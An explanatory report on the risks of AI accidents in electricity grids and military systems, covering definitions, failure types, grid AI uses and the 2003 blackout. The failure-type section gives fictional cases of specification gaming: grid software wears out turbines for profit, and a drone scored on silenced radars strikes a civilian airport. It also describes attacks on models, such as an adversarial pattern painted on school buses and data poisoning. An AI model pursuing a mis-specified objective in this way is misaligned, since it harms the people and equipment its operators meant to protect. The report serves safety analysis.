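# Risks of AI accidents in power grids and other critical infrastructure, compared with military settings

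## What counts as an AI accident, and how is its risk judged?

An AI accident is unintended harm that an artificial intelligence (AI) system's behaviour helped cause. The system may forecast, classify images, give advice or run machinery, and the harm may be an injury, a financial loss or a citywide power cut. The severity of an accident depends a good deal on the equipment around the AI. That equipment can do especially great damage in critical infrastructure and the armed forces. Critical infrastructure means the systems whose failure would seriously harm a society, such as electricity, water, transport and communications. The armed forces use AI to analyse intelligence, choose targets and guide weapons.

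Two words in the definition, "unintended" and "contributed", take some work to apply.

### Accidents, misuse and attacks

*The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) sorts cases from the AI Incident Database, a public archive of press reports, by whether anyone intended the harm. In an accident, nobody did. One example is a program that set the hours of home care for disabled people in Arkansas. Because it mishandled diabetes and cerebral palsy, it gave wrong results for more than 19% of the people it assessed. In misuse, a user turns an AI system to a harmful purpose that its developers did not intend, as when state-sponsored hackers used ChatGPT for phishing. In an attack, someone interferes with the AI system itself. *AI Accidents* (Arnold and Toner, 2021), a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes a hypothetical attack in which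 insurgents steal an air force's target-recognition software, work out which patterns it labels as enemy vehicles, and paint those patterns on school buses.

Weapons complicate the scheme because their makers intend harm. A guided missile strike is an accident if the missile hits a bus that software mistook for a tank, but not if it destroys the target its operator chose, however many soldiers die.

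Intent also comes in degrees. Negligence and reckless disregard of foreseeable harm lie between pure mishap and deliberate harm, and outsiders seldom know enough about a company's or a ministry's decisions to tell exactly where a case falls. Hoffmann treats doubtful cases as unintentional unless evidence points the other way. By that convention, a utility that skipped its tests has still had an accident, though whether a court should excuse it is a separate question. Hoffmann also counts harm as unintentional when an AI system works properly but does damage because somebody installed it in the wrong place.

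Definitions differ on how large the harm must be. OODA Loop's *AI Accidents Framework from the Georgetown University CSET* (2021) quotes the sociologist Charles Perrow, who used "accident" only for substantial damage that disrupts a subsystem or a whole system, and "incident" for trouble with a single part or unit. That distinction suits a power grid, where a burnt-out transformer is routine but a blackout is serious. It suits weapons less well, since a missile can destroy the wrong building without disrupting the force that fired it. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* defines an AI incident to include any disruption of the operation of critical infrastructure to which AI leads "directly or indirectly". The European Union's AI Act is stricter. As quoted in the European Commission's *Targeted stakeholder consultation on the Commissions guidance on incident reporting*, it counts a disruption of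 infrastructure as a "serious incident" only if the disruption is serious and irreversible. An overnight blackout caused by AI would meet the OECD's definition. It might well fall outside that clause of the Act, but it would qualify under another if it caused a death or serious damage to property.

### When does an accident belong to AI?

In *Adding Structure to AI Harm*, Hoffmann and Frase (2023) propose that AI "contributed" to a harm only if the harm would have been avoided had the system not been involved or had it behaved differently. The AI need not be the sole cause. They exclude the 2017 crash of a driverless metro train into a wall in Delhi, because staff had failed to apply its brakes after a maintenance check. They include the 2018 death of a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, who was struck by a test car that Uber had fitted with self-driving software.

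The Tempe crash also shows why people argue over attribution. According to US accident investigators in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, the software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her to the end, but it never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Uber had designed the system so that emergency braking was left to the human operator, who was looking down towards her phone until about one second before the collision. The investigators named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. They listed as contributing factors Uber's weak risk assessment and poor supervision of operators, the pedestrian's crossing away from a crosswalk while impaired, and thin state oversight of testing. They did not list the misclassification. The crash still passes Hoffmann and Frase's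 test, because a system that had recognised a pedestrian in time could have slowed the car. Passing the test shows that AI was involved in the accident, but it doesn't determine who was to blame.

The test can give different answers when the AI's fault is a failure to warn, depending on whether we imagine the system absent or behaving differently. Arnold and Toner imagine a tanker whose vision system misses floating debris on a foggy night. If the system were removed and nothing else changed, the ship would still hit the debris. But the system had been so good that captains had begun to do without a human lookout. The fair comparison is therefore with how people would have done the job if they had never had the AI. The working test is whether the harm would have occurred without the AI's output, if people or older software had done the same work.

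Deciding whether AI caused a harm takes records that outsiders rarely have. On a grid or in a military headquarters, somebody may have fed false data to a sound model, or a correct warning may have reached a person with no time to read it. Analysts dispute AI's part in the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, because they lack this kind of detail. *CSETv1_Annotator-3*, the AI Incident Database's coding guide for CSET's annotators, therefore allows "maybe" as well as "yes" and "no" for the link between technology and harm. The EU's *Artificial intelligence act* (2024) similarly requires a report even when there is only a "reasonable likelihood" of a causal link.

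### How an electricity grid works

A transmission grid is the high-voltage network that carries electricity from power stations to the local networks that serve homes and businesses. The wires store almost no energy, so at every moment power stations and batteries must supply as much as customers use, plus what the wires lose as heat.

The grid's frequency shows whether supply matches demand. Most power stations make alternating current with heavy spinning machines that turn in step across the network. The current reverses direction in time with them, completing 50 cycles a second in Europe and 60 in North America. When customers draw more power than the stations supply, the extra energy comes from the machines' rotation, so they slow down and the frequency falls. The frequency rises when supply exceeds demand. Operators keep it within a small fraction of a cycle per second of its target,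 because large departures can damage turbines and make generators disconnect.

Voltage, roughly the electrical pressure that drives current through the wires, must also stay within limits. Unlike frequency, it varies from place to place, so one district can have a voltage problem while the network as a whole is in balance. Each line can also overheat if it carries too much power.

A protective relay automatically disconnects a line, generator or load when its measurements cross a set limit, often within a fraction of a second. This protects the equipment, but the power that flowed through a disconnected line shifts at once to other lines.

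Control-room staff plan for such losses by the N-1 rule, which requires the grid to keep running within its limits after the loss of any single component. Every few minutes, software simulates the failure of each major line and generator in turn. If one of those failures would overload something else, the staff change the output of power stations or reroute power in advance. After a real loss, they must adjust the grid again so that it can withstand the next one. They work through operational technology, the computers and devices that monitor and control physical equipment. The rule protects against one loss at a time and certain combinations that planners have specifically prepared for, but it doesn't generally protect against several unrelated stations going offline at once.

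### Three ways for AI to fail

Arnold and Toner sort AI failures into three kinds, using a framework from researchers at the AI company DeepMind. Their scenarios are fictional, but most are based on real incidents.

A failure of *robustness* happens when abnormal or unfamiliar inputs make a system malfunction. An input is called out-of-distribution when it is unlike the data from which the model learned. In Arnold and Toner's grid example, a utility lets software start and stop its power stations according to predicted profits. During a routine debugging exercise, an engineer at the grid operator accidentally puts simulated data showing a huge surplus of power into a public feed. Somebody corrects the mistake within seconds, but the software has already begun to shut down several large stations, and the region loses power. The N-1 rule does not cover the loss of several stations at once.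 In their military example, a missile-defence system interprets an unusual glare over the Bering Strait as a salvo of missiles and launches interceptors, which Chinese commanders take for an attack.

In a failure of *specification*, the system pursues something subtly different from what its designers or operators wanted. In Arnold and Toner's example, the same utility installs a new version of the software that discards obviously false data. Prices rise during a long heat wave, and the program earns large profits by ramping the turbines rapidly up and down. In the fifth week, dozens of turbines fail. The data are correct and the program works as written, but its designers left wear out of the formula. A military example would be a drone whose software scores each attack by the number of radars silenced, and which strikes a civilian airport's radar because nothing in the score counts against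 it.

*Assurance* fails when people cannot adequately monitor or control a system while it runs. For example, a control-room program might recommend which power lines to switch without giving reasons. If it makes a mistake after a year of being right, the staff have no way to tell, so they carry out the recommendation. In a military setting, an air-defence system might label an aircraft hostile and fire within a few seconds, before the officer with the authority to stop it has finished reading the screen.

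These kinds overlap. The false surplus on the feed was a robustness problem, and it led to a blackout because nobody could step in before the stations began to shut down. The scheme is useful because the kinds have different remedies. Better input filtering would have prevented the first blackout but not the second.

### Who decides, and who acts

The effects of an AI error depend on what stands between the system's output and the physical world. In decision support, AI gives a person information or advice, such as a forecast of tomorrow's demand or a list of suspected targets, and the person decides what to do. With a human in the loop, the system prepares a particular action but needs a person's approval to carry it out. In closed-loop control, the system measures, decides and acts without waiting for approval. This last group includes autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and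 attack targets without further human action.

Power grids have relied on closed-loop control for generations, which strictly speaking includes protective relays. These controls use fixed settings that an engineer can write down and check. A machine-learning model in the same position would apply a rule that nobody wrote by hand.

CSET's annotators further divide automatic systems by whether a person can watch and override them in real time. Hoffmann calls that person "on the loop" and doubts how much the arrangement achieves, since people are bad at passive watching. US road-safety investigators found many crashes in which a car's driver-assistance system handed control back to the driver less than a second before impact.

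Requiring human approval in advance can also fail to provide a real check. Hoffmann describes how ETS, a testing organisation, used voice-recognition software to catch stand-ins in an English test for immigrants to the United Kingdom. Two staff members had to agree before ETS declared a result invalid. The software flagged 97% of the recordings, a rate that should have alarmed the reviewers, but they still declared more than half of the flagged tests invalid. The British government cancelled thousands of visas. Hoffmann thinks automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, is probably part of the explanation, though nobody knows what training the reviewers had.

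### Severity, likelihood and the tail

Risk combines severity (how much harm an accident does) with likelihood (how often such accidents are expected in a given period). The simplest method is to multiply the two for each kind of accident and add up the results, which gives an average loss per year.

That average can hide what matters most. For example, a system that has a $1 million accident every year and one that has a $1 billion accident every thousand years both lose an average of $1 million a year. The first system's owner can budget for repairs and learn from each accident. The second system will most likely run for decades without an accident and then do damage that no budget covers. Tail risk is the part of a risk that comes from rare, very large events.

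Tail risk is hard to measure. The second system has a 98% chance of going twenty years without an accident. If its true accident rate were ten times higher, that chance would still be 82%. Twenty years without an accident would rule out, with the usual 95% confidence, only rates above about one accident in seven years. Testing has a similar limit. Arnold and Toner point out that modern AI models have too many possible inputs to test exhaustively, and that checking a sample of decisions may show acceptable behaviour on average without giving confidence about extreme cases.

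Incident counts are of limited use for judging risk. The AI Incident Database had collected more than 1,200 incidents by October 2025, but Hoffmann warns that it depends on journalists and so overrepresents incidents that draw attention. The counts also can't be converted into accident rates, because nobody knows how many hours AI systems ran without incident.

Analysts therefore also look for conditions that make accidents more likely or larger. Arnold and Toner name five. Organisations under competitive pressure are tempted to deploy faulty systems and skimp on tests, and untrained or distracted users miss the resulting errors. In complex systems, a fault can spread along unnoticed connections. Events can also follow one another too fast for people to intervene, which safety researchers call tight coupling. And where many sites run the same model, a single flaw can disable them all at once,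 which engineers call a common-mode failure. Speed and shared models contribute most directly to the tail of rare, severe accidents, because they let one small error cause damage in many places before anybody has understood the first failure.

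## What does AI do on electricity grids today?

Grid operators that publish details of how they use AI, most of them in North America, use it mainly for forecasts and advice. People and conventional software (programs whose rules engineers wrote by hand) still make nearly all the decisions that change the flow of power on their transmission grids.

The less time a task allows, the less chance anybody has to approve it, so the fastest tasks have run without people for decades. Machine learning has made the least headway in those same tasks. Individual grids differ, but the usual arrangement is roughly this:

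| Task | Time scale | Usual software | Does a person approve the output? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning studies | Months to years | Conventional simulation, with machine learning on trial | Yes |
| Forecasts of demand, wind and sun | Hours to a week | Machine learning and older statistics | Staff can correct a forecast but rarely approve each number |
| Scheduling of maintenance outages | Days to months | Conventional, with language models on trial | Yes |
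| Advice in the control room | Minutes | Conventional simulation and alarms, with AI on trial | Yes |
| Dispatch (setting each power station's output) | About five minutes | Conventional optimisation | Staff supervise, but instructions go out automatically |
| Frequency control | Seconds | Conventional control | No |
| Protection | Milliseconds | Conventional relays | No |

### Planning and forecasts

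Before a new power station or data centre can connect to the transmission grid, engineers simulate its effect on the surrounding lines. At Southwest Power Pool, which runs the grid in part of the central United States, these studies take 18 to 27 months. *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025), an Idaho National Laboratory study of electricity transmission and distribution, describes an AI tool that Southwest Power Pool is developing with Hitachi and Nvidia. The operator hopes to cut the time by up to 80%, and applicants will still be able to get a conventional study for comparison. ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, is working with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on machine learning for the same kind of planning, according to *Machine Learning Curves* (Walton, 2026).

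Southern California Edison, a utility, has tried AI on its lower-voltage networks. Its engineers spend about six hours on a typical connection request, but because requests pile up, an answer takes 30 to 35 days. The developer, ThinkLabs AI, claims its system produces a recommendation and an engineering report in under 90 seconds. These are the company's own figures, from the Los Angeles Times' *ThinkLabs AI Teams with Southern California Edison to Explore AI-Powered Solutions* (2026), and they don't measure accuracy.

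Faster analysis could make a grid safer by letting operators check more scenarios. Hendrik Hamann of Brookhaven National Laboratory, quoted in POWER Magazine's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*, says the US grid has billions of plausible future scenarios, of which operators analyse a handful. His team trains models directly on voltages, power and frequency, and he reports speedups of up to a thousandfold over physics-based methods. But models have the fewest examples of the rare, stressed conditions that most need checking, and Stewart and colleagues list errors in "atypical or stressed conditions" among the risks of AI in these studies. Engineers have months to catch such an error, but if they miss it, it may stay in the design of the grid for years.

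Machine learning is best established in forecasting. According to ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), the Texas grid operator has built two forecasting tools. One estimates how much energy the state's batteries hold, and the other estimates the demand of large customers with flexible consumption. Every hour they issue forecasts for the next two hours in five-minute steps, and for the next day and week in hourly steps. ERCOT averages the results of seven kinds of model, which limits the effect of one bad model, and adds a neural network's forecast in some extreme weather. Staff use the tools to analyse problems in the electricity market.

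Staff and scheduling programs use forecasts to decide how many power stations to have ready, so a forecast can affect the grid without directly controlling any equipment. If the demand forecast for a cold evening is too low, the grid can be short of reserves even if nobody in the control room makes a mistake.

PJM, which runs the largest grid in the United States, has experimented with several uses of AI. *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes its potential as enormous but warns against expecting it overnight. ERCOT says progress is slow partly because much of its data is incomplete, inconsistent or hard to reach, few of its staff are ready to build machine-learning tools, and power engineers hesitate to trust a recommendation that nobody can explain.

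### Advice in the control room

California's grid operator, CAISO, is testing a language model for managing outages. Lines and power stations go out of service for maintenance, and staff must decide which can be out at the same time. They sift through many reports, some in free text, often under time pressure. In July 2025 the software company OATI announced a CAISO pilot of Genie, a tool that picks out the relevant terms, matches them with grid and weather data, and answers questions in ordinary language. It combines generative AI with other machine learning and hand-written rules.

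CAISO's *2025 Year in Review* says its generative AI pilot with OATI is meant to improve coordination of planned maintenance requests. According to Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot*, OATI consulted more than 200 CAISO staff before adapting the tool, which was intended to ease their work rather than make predictions. Smart Energy International's *California ISO pilots OATI's generative AI platform purpose-built for the energy industry* (2025) calls the pilot the first deployment of AI by a US grid operator. That can be true only of generative AI, since machine-learning forecasts are much older.

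The tool's summary might leave out a line that is already down for repairs, and an operator might then approve work on a neighbouring line. The conventional N-1 simulation should still show that the grid could no longer survive another loss. The mistake would affect the grid only if that check also failed, or if staff came to trust the summary enough to skip it.

Other tools deal with alarms, which can arrive by the hundred during a disturbance. EPRI (2026), the US power industry's research institute, offers a language-model tool that ranks alarms and answers plain-English questions about them. Anyone can test it online, but that is little evidence of how many control rooms rely on it. At a 2026 engineering conference in Montreal, OATI discussed field experience with such tools with CAISO, EPRI and Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. OATI's *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*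 is billed as an account of what actually runs in control rooms, but OATI sells the software and so has a commercial interest in the answer.

Some of the more ambitious advisory tools are still experimental. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory and Amazon Web Services plan to test tools that would help operators decide, for example, which lines to shut off during a wildfire. AZoM's *PNNL Utilizes Neuro-Symbolic AI to Manage Rapid Data Center Loads* explains that language models sometimes invent facts, so the researchers want to combine them with explicit knowledge of how electricity flows. They will run the tests in the laboratory's operations centre, away from the live grid. ERCOT also mentions the possibility that a language model could recommend load shedding (deliberately cutting off some customers to save the rest of the grid) in an emergency.

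In all of these cases, a person makes the decision. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the continent's reliability standards, said in a November 2024 white paper on AI in real-time operations that the operator should have the final say. In North American control rooms, NERC-certified staff already make such decisions. Stewart and colleagues cite a NERC warning that people often assume an AI system reasons as they do. Operators who assume this may approve a recommendation because it looks like something a colleague would suggest, so their approval protects the grid only to the extent that they can judge the advice.

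### Dispatch, frequency control and protection

About every five minutes, a dispatch program calculates the cheapest way to meet demand without overloading a line, then sends new output levels to the power stations. The program uses mathematical optimisation, and engineers can inspect every limit in it. Staff watch the results and can intervene, but they don't approve each instruction.

Errors can go unnoticed even in conventional dispatch. Most of the anomalies that ERCOT staff found in real-time prices came from erroneous data entering the dispatch program, and some could remain undetected for more than six months. ERCOT is developing a machine-learning tool to find them sooner. The tool would check the dispatch but not control it, so a mistake would leave a wrong price uncorrected or waste an analyst's time.

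ERCOT lists faster real-time optimisation only as a potential use. Its present program needs so much computing time that staff must limit what they study, and a neural network could approximate the answer much faster. Stewart and colleagues describe a hybrid design in which a neural network proposes an action and a physics-based program checks it before it is carried out. Nambiar goes further in *Artificial Intelligence*, an article for CAISO, and lists "automated responses to dynamic changes of grid conditions" among AI's possible benefits, but reports no system that does this.

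When a grid's frequency changes, governors on the turbines adjust the flow of steam, water or gas within seconds. A central program then corrects the remaining deviation by sending small adjustments to selected power stations every few seconds. Both follow formulas that engineers set in advance, as do the relays that disconnect faulty equipment within milliseconds. Researchers have trained experimental controllers in simulators to do some of this work. Stewart and colleagues list one commercial product under autonomous grid control, from Google's Tapestry project. However, their list covers what vendors offer, and elsewhere they describe Tapestry as a planning tool. No North American transmission operator appears to have announced that it lets a machine-learning model operate breakers or set frequency on its own.

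### Software that acts without approval

AI has more freedom at the edges of the grid, among batteries, solar panels, buildings and household appliances. Utilities and other companies coordinate this equipment with programs called distributed energy resource management systems. A program may have to decide when hundreds of batteries charge or discharge. Nobody could approve each command, so people set limits and the software chooses the commands within them. Stewart and colleagues list products from GE Vernova, Uplight and Kraken that use AI for this. The list doesn't show how many utilities have bought them, or how much of each product is machine learning.

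Other software controls demand. RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* describes two applications that have come into use in recent years. One automatically adjusts heating and cooling in commercial and industrial buildings. The other shifts consumption to cheaper hours, for instance by delaying a washing machine until the evening. In RAND's model of a bitterly cold week in Europe, the heating software more than doubled energy reserves and lowered average costs by about 10%. But if operators came to rely on those reserves, a faulty software update on a cold night could remove them when they were most needed.

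AI can also influence dispatch from outside the control room. Companies sell programs that set the prices that batteries and wind farms bid in the electricity market. The operator's conventional dispatch program then uses the bids to choose which plants and batteries run. These bidding programs resemble the profit-seeking software in Arnold and Toner's fictional blackout, but their bids pass through a dispatch program that enforces the grid's limits.

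The boldest claim for automatic control concerns Entergy Louisiana, a utility that uses smart-meter data to predict which local transformers are close to failure. Stewart and colleagues call it a successful example of closed-loop optimisation and repeat a trade-press report that it has prevented 536 outages and more than 48,000 outage minutes, partly by rerouting power automatically. The figures are plausible, at about 90 minutes per outage, but they depend on estimates of what would have happened otherwise. It's also unclear how much of the process AI controls automatically, because a crew has to replace a weak transformer and conventional automatic switches can reroute power without machine learning.

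Wildfire detection is another borderline case. California utilities use AI and sensors near power lines to detect dangerous conditions, and a warning can trigger a line's disconnection, according to Stewart and colleagues. They don't specify whether a person must confirm the warning first. If nobody does, a false alarm can cut power, though a missed fire could be far worse.

According to Stewart and colleagues, a utility can build an AI model itself, buy a product that includes AI, or install field devices, such as smart meters, that run AI locally. The meter company Itron, for example, is adding Nvidia processors to a platform that supports more than 13 million devices. Possible uses include local forecasting and voltage control. Large utilities can test a tool on their own equipment and negotiate with its supplier. Small ones generally buy what is on offer, and because they face lighter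 regulation, some have adopted cloud software faster than large ones. AI may well spread the same way, and small utilities, which are the least able to test AI systems, would then be using some of the least-tested ones.

Uneven adoption of AI may create its own risk. In thousands of RAND simulations, the grid's overall performance began to decline as more of its operators acquired AI. Operators with AI chose from a wider range of actions, which those without it struggled to understand. Because the operators were simulated, the result gives grid companies a reason to coordinate but doesn't predict how real operators will behave.

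### How much harm could each use do?

Stewart and colleagues rated the consequences of a failure in eleven uses of AI. For each use, they considered ten kinds of attack on machine learning, such as feeding a model false data or tampering with its training. They judged the possible results by criteria including cost, danger to life, damage to equipment, and the size and length of an outage. They then gave each use an overall colour from green to red.

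In the examples they work through, predictive maintenance has the lowest rating. False temperature or vibration readings can cause the model to schedule a machine's service too early or too late. Managing the utility's central store of data and models is rated higher. Locating faults on the network is rated higher still, because a wrong location sends the repair crew to the wrong place while customers wait. Autonomous grid control has the highest rating. A false frequency measurement could make the controller split the grid into separate parts or reconnect a line that should stay off.

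The ratings are expert judgements of severity and contain no estimate of likelihood. They are based on deliberate attacks, but many of the same failures could happen by accident. A broken sensor, for example, can send the same false reading as a hacker. Another entry describes a failure that needs no attacker. Operators keep correcting an autonomous controller to smooth out brief disturbances, and their corrections gradually teach it to abandon its more robust settings. A few of the last rows in the appendices seem to be misaligned. The entries for cybersecurity, for instance, describe market bidding in one table and household thermostats in the other.

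Stewart and colleagues also rated the harm of doing without AI. They rated that harm "high" for fault detection, because manual searches may prolong outages and leave dangerous lines live. For autonomous grid control, they rated it only "moderate", while they rated the harm of failure highest of all. By these ratings, handing real-time control to AI offers a utility the least gain relative to what it might lose. They accept full automation for messages to customers about outages, but want a person to supervise any AI that controls a transmission breaker.

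Their deployment taxonomy, a scheme for deciding where a model should run, follows the same logic:

| Where the model runs | Consequence of the tasks it suits |
|---|---|
| Public cloud | Low |
| Cloud, with data on the utility's premises | Moderate |
| Private cloud | Medium to high |
| Utility's own premises | Moderate to high |
| Field devices | High |
| Several linked sites ("federated") | High, in real time |

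An AI model used for urgent control would need to run on a device in the substation, because a cloud service would be too slow or too easily cut off. These devices have little computing power, so the most dangerous tasks would go to some of the smallest models. A small model may be easier to test, but it may also perform worse in new situations.

### Has AI control caused an outage?

As of October 2026, no operator or official inquiry seems to have publicly blamed a power cut on a machine-learning system controlling a grid. Large blackouts are investigated at length, so this is some evidence that AI control has not been a common cause of them. It is much weaker evidence that AI control is safe, because AI has had very little control over grids.

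Suppose fifty utilities had each run an AI controller for two years, and no controller had caused an outage. If the controllers were similar and failed independently, those hundred controller-years would rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about one outage per controller every 33 years. A grid with many controllers could still have outages fairly often. If all fifty utilities ran the same model, failures would not be independent, so the record would be even weaker evidence against a flaw that appears only in a rare heat wave.

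AI may also have contributed to outages without anyone recording it. Utilities usually classify local power cuts by physical cause, such as a fallen tree or a failed transformer. If a maintenance model had overlooked that transformer, the record might look the same. A report might also describe a forecast that left a grid short of power only as a forecast error, whether it came from a neural network or an older formula. Stewart and colleagues expect opaque models to make investigations of autonomous control harder too.

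Outside scrutiny of utilities' AI has only begun. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* reports that New York has audited its utilities' use of AI and found a risk in their "growing dependency" on it. Utilities can become more dependent on AI without formally giving it authority, as staff stop doing the work themselves and lose the skill to notice a bad answer.

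## How does one failure on a grid become a blackout?

A grid can normally lose a power line without anybody's lights going out. A regional blackout usually takes a cascading failure, in which each failure strains other components until they fail too. The strain can spread through overloaded lines or through changes in voltage or frequency. The evidence on cascades comes from blackouts in which AI had no part. Official teams investigated two of these in detail, the North American blackout of 14 August 2003 and the Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025.

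### Overloaded lines

Operators generally can't send power down a chosen line. Power spreads over every available path between power stations and customers, and more of it flows along paths with lower impedance (opposition to alternating current). So when a line is disconnected, its share of the power moves to the other lines, whether or not they have the capacity to carry it.

Suppose three identical parallel lines link a group of power stations to a city. Each is rated at 400 megawatts (MW) and carries 300 MW, for a total of 900 MW. If one line trips (disconnects automatically), the other two must carry 450 MW each. This overloads them, so they trip too, and the city loses its supply. If the total had been 750 MW, the two remaining lines would have carried 375 MW each after the first trip and stayed connected.

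If one of the three lines fails, each surviving line carries half the total flow, F. Since F/2 must not exceed 400 MW, the N-1 limit on F is 800 MW. For n identical lines, each with a rating of R, the limit is (n − 1) × R. Together the three lines could carry 1,200 MW, so the limit keeps a third of their capacity in reserve. Between 800 and 1,200 MW, every line is within its rating, but losing one would overload the other two. Operators can detect this danger only by calculating what the flows would be after a loss.

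Losing a line also lowers the N-1 limit. With two lines left, the limit is 400 MW, because one line would have to carry everything if the other tripped. The city that survived the first loss at 750 MW is therefore exposed to a second until its operators bring in 350 MW by another route or cut off some customers. In 2003, North American rules gave operators at most 30 minutes to correct this, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004).

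Real lines are rarely identical, which makes it hard to guess which losses are dangerous. Suppose one of the three lines has half the impedance of the others, so it carries twice as much power as each of them. At a total of 750 MW, it carries 375 MW and the others carry 187.5 MW each. If the low-impedance line trips, the other two carry 375 MW each and stay in service. If one of the other two trips instead, the low-impedance line has to carry 500 MW and fails. The N-1 limit for this arrangement is only 600 MW.

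An overloaded line doesn't always disconnect immediately. The current heats the metal, which expands, and the line sags. It may take 20 minutes or more to sag into a tree or another wire and cause a short circuit, which makes the protective relays disconnect it. Operators can use that time to reduce the load.

Some relays remove that time. The most common kind on transmission lines divides voltage by current. A short circuit produces a low voltage and a very high current, so a small result normally indicates a fault. But a heavily loaded line in an area of low voltage can produce an equally small result. The relay then disconnects a line that has no fault, and the power the line was carrying shifts to neighbouring lines.

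### Voltage and frequency

Voltage depends largely on reactive power, the energy that moves back and forth to sustain the electric and magnetic fields in motors, transformers and power lines. It does no useful work for customers, but a local shortage lowers the voltage and a surplus raises it. Reactive power doesn't travel far over heavily loaded lines, so operators must balance it locally.

Transmission lines produce reactive power when lightly loaded and consume it when heavily loaded. When a line trips, the lines that take over its load therefore tend to pull the voltage down. Delivering the same power at a lower voltage takes more current, which heats the lines further. If the voltage falls far enough, protection systems disconnect generators, and the area loses the reactive power they were supplying.

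Rising voltage can also cause a cascade. Excessive voltage can break down insulation, so power stations disconnect when the voltage is too high. If those stations were absorbing reactive power, losing them raises the voltage further, and more stations disconnect.

Frequency becomes the main danger once enough lines have tripped to split the grid into "islands", areas with no working connection to one another. In an island with too little generation, the frequency falls until relays cut off blocks of customers, which engineers call under-frequency load shedding. In much of the American northeast in 2003, load shedding began when the frequency fell from its normal 60 cycles a second to 59.3. The last block of customers was cut off just above 57.5, the frequency at which protective equipment would disconnect the generators. Load shedding prevents a blackout in an island only if it cuts enough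 demand before the generators disconnect.

### North America, 14 August 2003

The 2003 blackout affected about 50 million people and 61,800 MW of demand in eight US states and Ontario, Canada. It started in northern Ohio, where the utility FirstEnergy ran the grid. The Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO), a regional coordinator, monitored FirstEnergy and its neighbours. By mid-afternoon, both organisations had lost the use of software that should have warned them of trouble.

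MISO's difficulties began at about 12:15 with out-of-date information. Its state estimator, a program that calculates the condition of the network from scattered measurements, treated a disconnected line as working and couldn't reconcile the results. An analyst switched off the program's automatic five-minute cycle to fix the problem, then forgot to switch it back on and went to lunch. MISO staff noticed at about 14:40, but the program failed again because it had the wrong status for a second line. It didn't return to full automatic operation until 16:04. For most of the afternoon, MISO had no reliable way to simulate the effects of the next loss.

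At 13:31, a 597 MW generating unit near Cleveland shut down, and FirstEnergy had to bring in more power over long lines. The grid still met the N-1 rule, but FirstEnergy's staff didn't run the simulation that would have shown how little margin was left.

FirstEnergy's alarms stopped working shortly after 14:14. The alarm program stalled while processing an event, and new data built up until it overflowed the memory reserved for it. The control system wasn't set up to report that the alarms had failed. At 14:41 the computer running the program failed too. A backup took over with the program still stalled, and it failed 13 minutes later. Automatic messages alerted the company's computer staff, who restarted the main computer by 15:08 and believed they had solved the problem. They didn't check with the control room, where the alarms still weren't working.

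The rest of the control system went on collecting accurate measurements. Operators who knew that the alarms had failed could have searched the screens by hand, slowly. But they didn't know, so they took the absence of alarms to mean that their lines were working. Over the next hour, they lost these:

| Time | Line | Load when it tripped | Immediate cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15:05:41 | Harding–Chamberlin (345 kilovolts) | 44% of emergency rating | Tree |
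| 15:32:03 | Hanna–Juniper (345 kilovolts) | 88% of emergency rating | Tree |
| 15:41:35 | Star–South Canton (345 kilovolts) | 93% of emergency rating | Tree |
| 15:39 to 16:09 | Sixteen lines of 138 kilovolts | Many overloaded, some above 150% of normal rating | Mostly sagging wires and a failed circuit breaker |
| 16:05:57 | Sammis–Star (345 kilovolts) | About 120% of rating | Relay response to overload and low voltage |

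The first three lines failed because FirstEnergy had let trees grow into the space beneath them, not because they were loaded beyond their emergency ratings. But each loss pushed power onto other lines, as in the three-line example. When Hanna–Juniper tripped, the load on Star–South Canton jumped from an estimated 82% of its normal rating to 120%. After Star–South Canton also tripped, the smaller lines had to carry more power than they could sustain.

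FirstEnergy's grid stopped meeting the N-1 rule at 15:05:41, when the first of these lines tripped. The company then had 30 minutes to restore its safety margin, but the second line tripped after 26. American Electric Power, which ran the neighbouring grid, had already called at 14:32 to ask about a brief interruption on the Star–South Canton line, and it called again at 15:19. FirstEnergy's operator replied that he had no alarms and saw no problem. From 15:35, operators at the Perry nuclear plant reported voltage spikes. At 15:42 a FirstEnergy operator told the computer staff that there was "something seriously sick" in the system, but the control room never formally declared an emergency.

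Cutting off some customers could have prevented the blackout. Simulations by the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force indicated that shedding between 500 and 1,000 MW of load in the Cleveland and Akron area before 15:41 would have kept the Sammis–Star line in service. Just before 16:05:57, the amount needed had grown to 1,500 MW.

Working alarms alone might not have been enough. FirstEnergy could disconnect few customers by remote control, and it had no system to disconnect them automatically when voltage fell. Its operators had never practised this kind of emergency on a simulator. Still, because the alarms failed silently, the operators lost most of an hour in which they might have called for help and started cutting demand.

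After Sammis–Star tripped, the power serving northern Ohio had to take longer routes. For about three minutes, the grid settled after each new loss. At 16:08:59 and 16:09:06, two more large lines tripped, cutting off the routes from southern and western Ohio. Lines across Michigan began tripping at 16:10:36, and about two seconds later Cleveland lost its last major connection to the east.

The only major path left for power to reach Cleveland, Toledo and Detroit ran around Lake Erie, through Pennsylvania, New York and Ontario. The flow from Ontario into Michigan surged to 3,700 MW, then reversed within about a second to 2,100 MW from Michigan into Ontario. Relays responded to the surge as they would to a short circuit and disconnected the lines between Pennsylvania and New York. By 16:10:45, the northeast had separated from the rest of the eastern grid and had too little generation to meet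 its demand.

Automatic load shedding cut more than 10,600 MW of demand in New York and 7,800 MW in Ontario. It could not stabilise most of the area, because power and frequency were swinging violently and many generators disconnected too early. The island broke into smaller ones, several of which collapsed. By 16:13 more than 508 generating units at 265 power stations had shut down. Parts of the United States had no power for four days.

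The 2003 blackout was not an AI accident. FirstEnergy's alarm program was conventional software in use since 1995, and the relays followed settings engineers had chosen. The alarm failure hid the problem while people could still deal with it, and the relays then spread the damage faster than people could respond.

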